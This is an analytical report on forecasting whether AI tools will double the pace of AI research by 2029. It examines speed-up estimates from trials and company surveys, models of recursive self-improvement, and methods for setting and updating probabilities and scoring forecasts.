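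| Share of time that AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 4 times | 10 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 10 |

Once AI makes coding ten times as fast, further improvements in coding speed hardly speed up research, and extending AI to more of the work helps much more. Research can't run twice as fast unless AI speeds up more than half of the work.

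The share p must describe how researchers spent their time before they had AI. Suppose a researcher now spends 30% of the week on coding and does it four times as fast as by hand. Without AI, this week's work would have taken 0.7 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 weeks, which is a speed-up of 1.9. But someone who spent 30% of the week on coding before AI gets a speed-up of only 1.29 from the same tool. The 1.9 figure includes code that nobody would have written by hand.

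Code that people would not have written without AI can make the speedup look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so Claude did not save anyone four years of work. A fair measurement uses projects that people would have done anyway.

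Faster coding can also slow down other stages. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. If coding took 30% of a project's time and became instant, the project would go 1.43 times as fast. If review also grew from 10% to 20% of the project's original time, the speed-up would fall to 1.25.

### Limited compute for experiments

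Faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

They treat researchers and compute as inputs to a single quantity, research effort. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much it contributes at the margin. Otherwise, the developer could get more research for the same money by moving some of it elsewhere. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With L for the researchers' output and E for compute, effort is then

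effort = L^(1/3) · E^(2/3)

If AI doubles what each researcher can do and compute stays fixed, effort rises by only 26%. A tenfold increase raises it 2.2 times.

This formula assumes that researchers can always partly make up for scarce compute, for example by thinking harder about which experiment to run. If they can't do this so easily, the limit is stricter. Amdahl's law, with p equal to a third, describes one such case. A tenfold increase in researchers' output then multiplies effort by 1.43, and even infinitely fast researchers could multiply it by only 1.5.

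Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on leading AI companies to test whether researchers and compute can readily replace each other. They can in one version of the model, but not in another that allows for the growing size of the best models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest the cheap alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

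AI agents also use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, so much of this growth could reflect the low starting point.

### What trials and surveys have found

METR ran the best-known randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

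In both conditions, the developers could use their ordinary software, much as in the second draft question. But their tasks took about two hours on average and were mostly maintenance, while that question requires research projects of at least two weeks. The AI tools they used are also long out of date.

METR had trouble finding a control group for its follow-up, which began later in 2025, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, and the missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was.

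| Measurement | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | random assignment |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | 1.22 | random assignment, with tasks missing |
| METR's follow-up, new developers | 1.04 | random assignment, with tasks missing |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | self-reported |
| Anthropic's poll of research staff, March 2026 | about 4 | self-reported |

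Anthropic's poll asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. This wording avoids counting work they took on only because they had AI. But by Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up is possible only if at most a quarter of their former work still takes as long as before. That seems hard to achieve for people who also attend meetings and wait for experiments.

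Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, also warns that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold estimate to 2.7. Anthropic's staff may be better judges because they have more experience with AI, but they also work for the company that sells it.

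### Choosing what to try next

Research judgement is important because, under Amdahl's law, the work that remains with people limits the total speed-up. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to pursue an unhelpful direction. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

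Cunningham and colleagues cite the improvement to 64% as evidence for acceleration. However, Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people made poor choices. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 42% of the time. The trend between models is more informative than any single percentage, and it suggests that their judgement is improving.

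Studies of AI-generated research ideas give mixed results. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that experts rated AI-generated ideas higher than human ones. In a follow-up, researchers carried out both kinds of ideas, and ratings fell much further for the AI-generated ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both the ideas it chose and how it carried them out.

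Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research and engineering more broadly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to work without any human in the loop. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic made these ratings from its own records, such as Slack messages, so they are self-reported too.

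The index can't be converted directly into a speed-up. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and barely affects the other 10%. If the work it leads goes 10 times as fast and the work it collaborates on goes 1.5 times as fast, the whole goes 1.8 times as fast. If the collaborative work instead goes 3 times as fast, the whole goes 2.9 times as fast, though the index is the same. The calculation also treats the percentages as shares of the time the work took before AI, although the index describes the mix of work in 2026.

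OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026, when it announced it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. In more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, people still had to step in. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the critic Theo Jaffee takes OpenAI's data as evidence that AI can't yet fully automate even small research tasks. But AI can save a lot of time without fully automating a task, because a person who steps in for ten minutes may still save several hours of work.

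### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

Anthropic watches for a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no such acceleration. In early November, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged that its pace could now be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse argued that the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

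METR's examination suggests that Anthropic may be close to the threshold but has probably not crossed it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. The ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, would give 1.4 and 2.4.

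This calculation measures only the additional effect of AI since October 2025. Anthropic's engineers already used AI before then, so its total effect compared with having no AI should be larger. However, the 80% is a guess that relies partly on private data. METR says it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a larger staff and more compute for experiments remain possible causes.

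Naam was more sceptical in September. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he argued that AI automates only short stretches of research, that each increase in capability will speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign of acceleration yet. METR's later estimate weakens this last argument, at least for Anthropic, but doesn't address his other arguments. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress now requires more research spending.

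Compute prices could provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip becomes more useful and people should pay more for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd saw a possible rise in prices in spring 2026. He concluded that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Prices are a weak signal, though, because demand from ordinary customers can also raise them.

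### When the gains compound

AI that improves research leads to better AI, which can improve research further. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop to find out when progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

k = r · u · c > 1

Here c is the number of points that a model gains on Epoch AI's index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, and u is the proportion by which each extra point raises research effort. The long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort is r, which is low if new ideas quickly become harder to find.

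Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. They estimate c at 6.5 from Epoch AI's data on compute and index scores. The loop is therefore strong enough only if u is above 1/6.5, which means each point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate u from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, which makes k about 0.56. They conclude that the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself over this period, even if the fourfold estimate is right.

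The table shows how this affects the number of years needed to triple algorithmic efficiency three times in a row if the first tripling takes one year and researchers and compute stay fixed. It assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery.

| Extra research effort per index point | First tripling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
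| 20% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the first row, better AI helps, but its contribution grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding new ideas, while in the last row it grows faster.

Progress can accelerate even if k is below 1, because developers keep adding researchers and compute. If these raise efficiency by one unit, the better AI that results raises it by a further k units, then k², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). In this model, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate by that total. With k at 0.56, progress would run 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. For progress to run 1.5 times as fast, k only has to be a third, which requires about 5% more research effort per index point. These multipliers follow from Cunningham and colleagues' model, though they don't calculate them. A lasting acceleration of the kind in the third draft question therefore requires a much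 weaker loop than an intelligence explosion does.

The conclusion that k is below 1 depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year that includes later stages of training. The newer estimate would make r equal to ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and k equal to 1.2, so the loop would already sustain itself. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, k would be 0.47.

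The average of 9% per point may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold speed-up came with the last 8 of the 16 points, u would now be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is rising because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

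Errors in the other direction are just as plausible. If the true speed-up is 1.4 to 2, as in METR's survey, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong to sustain itself, instead of 1.8 times. If the fourfold estimate is right but researchers account for only a third of research effort, the loop would have to be 5.3 times as strong. Naam estimates that it needs to become roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. A lower estimate of how much AI helps is enough to explain most of the gap between his figure and that of Cunningham and colleagues.

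Even a strong feedback loop may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some methods also have a fixed limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

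### If AI could do all of the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI could do every part of AI research. Better software would then let the same chips do more research without additional people. They conclude that progress could plausibly keep speeding up through software improvements alone.

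The argument in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) depends on the return to research, r. Doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. When AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency roughly doubles the research that existing chips can do. If r is above 1, that extra research more than doubles efficiency again, so each doubling comes faster than the last.

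Eth and Davidson estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of fixed quality fell 18-fold from 2012 to 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 18 months, r would be 18/15, or 1.2. Across several fields, Eth and Davidson find that software probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows.

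This method overestimates r if compute for experiments has grown faster than the number of researchers, because some of the progress came from the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues include compute and get a value of 1, exactly at the boundary. Their finding of a weak loop doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, because they apply the model to a period when AI did only part of the research.

Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles. The first is that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once. They reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This argument is strongest for ideas that researchers can test on small models. The transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale, and small experiments could miss or underestimate a similar improvement.

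The second obstacle is the time it takes to train each new model. If training takes four months, there can be at most three generations a year, however quickly AI does the research in between. Developers could use better algorithms to shorten training, but then they couldn't use the same efficiency gains to train a more capable model.

Eth and Davidson also expect automated researchers to far outnumber today's leading human researchers. Extra researchers help less if they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. Naam argued in a later post that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe.

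### Lambert's objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, objected to such forecasts in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI eventually makes research a hundred times as fast or more. In his view, this could happen only if coding and efficient use of compute were the bottlenecks in research. He thinks researchers depend more on examining data, building intuition and taking chances on large experiments.

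Lambert gives an example from his own work on Tülu 3, an open model. His team added a small set of artificial examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and its mathematics and reasoning also improved. He calls this a lucky find. An agent trying to improve a mathematics score might not have tested those data.

Lambert also argued that benchmarks exaggerate progress because developers treat them as training goals and buy data that closely resemble the questions. This could explain part of the rise in the index since 2024, but not a real increase in researchers' output. A trial in which researchers choose their own projects would therefore be stronger evidence than another rise in the index.

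Some of Lambert's predictions now look wrong. He doubted that companies would give scarce compute to automated researchers, but Mint reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. He also expected no obvious acceleration, but METR has since estimated an acceleration at Anthropic. One reader, who thought a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion was likely, replied to him that AI might automate all research engineering within a few years, and that people might then need only about five years to automate the rest of the research, even without AI's help.

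His argument about judgement has held up better. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who covers AI, expects these gaps to close. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026 through persistence and a supply of easy targets.

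The comparison with mathematics fits some parts of AI research better than others. A computer can check whether a training program reaches the same loss with less compute, just as it can check a proof, but it can't easily check whether a new dataset will make a model more useful in two years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect a self-sustaining acceleration to come sooner in narrow, easily tested abilities than in broad ones. If they are right, a forecast question about the training compute needed for a fixed loss could resolve Yes years before one about what models can do in ordinary work.

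## Setting a probability and updating it over several years

A forecaster can turn this evidence into a probability by splitting the claim into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying those chances together. With the illustrative numbers below, the chance that transformer models double the pace of progress by the end of 2029 is about 22%. Past forecasts of AI progress suggest that such a figure needs only a slight correction. Most of the later work is recording the right evidence and not overreacting to it.

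### Multiplying three probabilities

The pace here is in halvings of required training compute per year, as in the third draft question. The claim holds if three things happen:

1. By the end of 2029, the pace is at least double that of 2025 (probability 0.4).
2. If so, AI research tools are the main cause (0.6).
3. If they are, the tools are transformer-derived (0.9).

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216

The closest published estimate for the doubling comes from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The experts' median probability that progress would become three times as fast before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

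The threefold acceleration in that METR study is much harder to reach than the doubling here. METR used effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, and asked whether it would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and tripling that pace means growing 15³-fold, or 3,375-fold. If training compute still grows fivefold, algorithms must become 675 times as efficient in a year, which is almost six years of normal progress. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone, from threefold to ninefold a year, would make effective compute grow only 1.4 times as fast.

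The doubling also has an extra year to happen, so someone who accepts the experts' 20% could reasonably give it a 40% chance. But if algorithms were already improving sixfold a year in 2025, as the newer estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests, a doubling would require 36-fold improvement a year, and 40% would seem high.

The forecaster has to decide what "main cause" means, for example one that explains more than half of the increase. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration favours a probability above 0.5, but it concerns a single company, and extra researchers or chips could explain more of the change across the field. Experts also disagree about how likely automation is to speed up AI research dramatically, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET on a workshop it held in July 2025.

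The 0.9 probability for architecture depends on how long transformers keep their lead. Metaculus forecasters gave them a 98% chance of still leading in January 2027, but the Manifold market on Carlini's question gave a 52% chance that the best system in January 2030 would be a slightly modified transformer. Using 0.52 would lower the product to 12%. But that market had just four traders, and it counts text diffusion models against transformers. The relevant date is also earlier than 2030, because the tools that cause an acceleration must exist before it happens. A figure near 0.9 is defensible unless hybrids with few attention layers become the leading systems.

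### Why the product is often too low

The calculation needs the probability that AI tools will become the main cause of faster progress by 2029, given that the pace has already doubled. Capable AI tools are much more common in futures where it has, so this probability is higher than the one for all futures. A common mistake is to estimate each step on its own. A forecaster who does this might say 0.35, because in many possible futures progress doesn't speed up at all. Multiplying by 0.35 instead of 0.6 lowers the result to 13%.

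A chain of steps also covers only one way the question could resolve Yes. Suppose Yes also covers cases where larger budgets contributed most, but the pace would not have doubled without AI tools. The 0.6 might then rise to 0.8, which would raise the product to 29%.

Caution about each step compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If six steps each have a true probability of 0.95, the probability that all six happen is 74%. A forecaster who cautiously puts each at 0.85 gets 38%. A few steps that evidence can inform are therefore better than many small ones.

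It is useful to check the estimate by listing the ways the question could resolve No, which are no doubling (60%), a doubling with another main cause (16%), and a doubling caused by tools that are not transformer-derived (2.4%). If 16% seems too high for other causes, then the 0.6 probability that tools are the main cause, given a doubling, is too low.

The forecaster should also estimate the probability of the whole claim directly before multiplying the steps. If the direct estimate is 30%, the chance of a doubling would have to be 0.56 for the product to match, with the other two numbers unchanged. A forecaster who finds 0.56 implausible should lower the direct estimate or change another step.

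### How forecasters have done on AI progress

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. These errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled all the questions, leaving no sign of bias.

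The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on the logarithmic score Prieto used, where zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers was 2.17. Accuracy didn't noticeably worsen as the time to resolution grew from under a year to about two years, which is mildly encouraging for longer forecasts.

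The Forecasting Research Institute found larger errors in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI systems reached scores on three benchmarks, and a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, that participants had thought unlikely. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% probability, and experts 24.6%.

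That tournament also covered subjects such as climate technology. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that the previous best models had solved three between them. A model that solves a fifth of such problems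 on average would solve at least five of 15 about 16% of the time, so luck could explain some of the jump.

Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a similar case. Its author, who now works at METR, made forecasts on 14 January 2026 and decided within weeks that those for software engineering were much too conservative.

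A survey for 2025 had better results. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
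| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

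The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. As a group, they gave too little weight to the other way a model could qualify under OpenAI's rule, which was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

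### How much to correct for these errors

This record supports raising forecasts of benchmark scores, or at least assuming that the current trend will continue rather than slow down. It gives much less reason to raise the probability of an acceleration. If an index rises 15 points every year, a forecaster who expects 10 will be too low each time, even though progress never speeds up.

The tournament results also contain fewer independent surprises than they seem to. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, so experts who underestimated those models were bound to get several forecasts wrong at once. Outside the benchmarks, the experts erred in both directions, overestimating computing power and underestimating revenue.

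A small upward correction is reasonable. Raising the odds of a doubling by a fifth increases its probability from 0.40 to 0.44 and the final answer from 22% to 24%. A larger correction would need evidence about past forecasts of the pace itself, and the reviews above contain hardly any.

### What to record each quarter

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI research is done by AI systems and what effects this has. It recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. Six indicators cover the main uncertainties in the three-step forecast. The thresholds below are suggestions that a forecaster should adjust before seeing the next results.

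| Indicator | When to record | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, slope over two years | quarterly | above 23 points a year | below 12 points a year |
| METR's time horizons, doubling time on one task set | quarterly | under 60 days | over 180 days |
| Training compute for a fixed performance | yearly | halves at least 1.5 times as often as in 2025 | halves no more often than in 2025 |
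| Randomised trials on research projects | quarterly search | speed-up of at least 1.5 | speed-up below 1.2 |
| Number of researchers and research compute | yearly | both grow as before while progress speeds up | either grows fast enough to explain the speed-up |
| Best model with a published design | quarterly | little effect if still a transformer | less than half of its token-mixing layers use self-attention |

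The first three indicators concern the pace of progress, the next two concern its cause, and the last concerns the architecture. Recording them should take about a day each quarter. Once a year, the forecaster should also re-estimate all three steps from scratch, to catch changes too slow to cross a threshold in any single quarter.

A quarterly schedule can be hard to keep, even for professional forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, planned to publish updates every quarter, but other work delayed its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) until August.

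A threshold is useful only if the result could be surprising. In METR's pilot study, neither the superforecasters nor the experts expected to learn much from a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected one by 2027. Success on open-ended projects that take people a month would have raised the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, but the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%.

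Writing down the thresholds in advance also prevents a forecaster from deciding afterwards that a result was expected. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster said their timelines would shorten considerably if METR's trend were very obviously growing faster than exponentially. That is a good start, but two people could disagree about what is obvious. They would be less likely to disagree about a numerical threshold, such as a doubling time under 60 days.

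The AI Futures Project also recorded its 2025 forecasts in advance and compared them with the results. It found this useful enough to repeat, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### When a source changes

The forecaster should save a dated copy of every source each quarter, including the data file and its version number, because otherwise it would be hard to tell a bad forecast from one based on old information. Epoch AI first gave the 2025 OSWorld result as 66.3% in its review and later changed it to 72.6%. The survey's organisers also updated their reference figures several weeks after it opened, so some people reasoned from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified and others from 71.7%.

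If a publisher revises a measure, the forecaster should recalculate the whole series with the new version. If the publisher discontinues it, the forecaster can switch to a replacement that covers at least five of the same models, and use those models to put both series on one scale. If no such replacement exists, the forecaster should drop the indicator and leave the probability unchanged. One question in the 2025 survey lost its measure this way when OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework that April, so nobody could say whether the rating would have risen.

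Revising a measure can also change a forecast, even without any new progress in AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His reasons included results from new models and a switch to METR's revised task set. To separate the two effects, a forecaster can first recalculate the old forecast with the revised measure and the old models, then add the new models and attribute only the second change to new progress.

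### Updating on a result

Bayes' rule determines how far a result should move a forecast. It works with odds, the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

new odds = old odds × P(result if Yes)/P(result if No)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the forecast is 30% and a randomised trial finds that transformer models make research at least 1.5 times as fast. The forecaster thinks such a finding had a 60% chance of appearing this year if the answer is Yes and a 20% chance if it is No. The likelihood ratio is 3, so

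0.30/0.70 × 3 = 1.29

and the new probability is 1.29/2.29, or about 56%.

If no such finding appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the forecast falls from 30% to about 18%. Before the year begins, the chance of the finding is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.32 × 56% + 0.68 × 18%, or about 30%. This matches the current forecast, so a forecaster who expects to raise the probability whatever happens should raise it now.

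Published updates are often smaller than the factor of three in this example. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lowered the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.53 for everything the researcher learned in most of a year.

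Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later described evidence in the opposite direction. Two models beat expectations, which did not justify much of an update by itself because some models are bound to improve by unusually large amounts. Then their successors did too. Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that the expected trend is wrong, so they justify a larger update than one unusually good model.

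The forecast should also fall as the deadline approaches without a doubling. If the yearly chance of a doubling is constant over the three years from the end of 2026, the 40% chance falls to 29% after one year without a doubling and 16% after two. This lowers the final answer from 22% to 16% and then 8%. The decline should be slower if better AI tools make a doubling more likely in later years, or if estimates of algorithmic progress arrive too late to show whether one has already happened.

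### Counting one cause twice

Suppose Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both start rising faster, and each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by both ratios would raise a forecast from 30% to 79%. But one new model with better coding skills could raise both measures, so the second result adds little evidence.

The forecaster should estimate how likely the second result was given the first. If the index had already sped up, METR's horizons might also have sped up 90% of the time with a Yes and 75% of the time with a No. The second ratio would then be only 1.2, and the forecast would rise to 61%, not 79%.

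The same applies to reports from a single company. An employee survey, a count of AI-written code and a rating of how much research AI leads may all rise after one new model comes out. A practical rule is to group the indicators by cause first, then give each group one likelihood ratio. In the schedule above, the index and the time horizons belong in one group, and a randomised trial with outside researchers belongs in another.

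### Company figures that nobody else can check

Developers have the best data on how much AI speeds up their research, but they also have a commercial interest in what the public believes about it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may omit weak test results or report them selectively. Forecasters have to allow for this when they set the likelihood ratio for a company's claim. If a company would announce a large speed-up 90% of the time when the answer is Yes and 60% of the time when it is No, the ratio is 1.5, and a forecast of 30% rises only to 39%.

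Forecasters can also misjudge a company's motives. In the 2025 survey, many expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since these might suggest dangerous abilities and invite scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why the median forecast was 20 points too low.

To get better data, Chan and colleagues propose that outside groups use public sources to estimate headcounts and how companies divide their compute. They also propose that companies show sensitive figures to auditors or governments, which could then publish industry totals. METR's examination of Anthropic is an early example of an outside check. Until such checks are common, it makes sense to cap the combined likelihood ratio of all unverified company figures in a year at about 1.5.

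### Moving thresholds

A forecaster who predicted a doubling may be tempted to count a 60% increase as close enough, while a sceptic may demand a tripling once the pace has doubled. The remedy is to treat any change of wording as a new question, and to keep the old forecast on record and score it under its original rule, even if the new wording is better.

The starting point can also change if a later study revises the estimate for 2025. The forecaster should therefore specify that the answer depends on the ratio of the later figure to the 2025 figure, and that both figures must come from the same method.

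### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Metaculus median of 31.5% from October 2024 would score

(0.315 − 1)² = 0.469 if the answer is Yes

(0.315 − 0)² = 0.099 if the answer is No

The fair way to score a forecast that changes over time is to average its score over the whole period. If the answer is Yes, someone who forecasts 30% for two years and 56% for the third would average 0.39. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.19 and ignore the less accurate forecast from the first two years.

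A single score is weak evidence of skill. Suppose the true chance is 31.5%, and one forecaster says 31.5% while another says 10%. If the answer is No, which will happen 68.5% of the time, the second forecaster scores 0.01 and beats the accurate one. Over many such questions, the accurate forecaster would average 0.216 and the other 0.262, but individual scores vary so much that it would take about 75 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

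In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts that three of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three rose. Two forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but the average score was 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time would have scored. With only three questions, this is weak evidence that the forecasters lacked skill.

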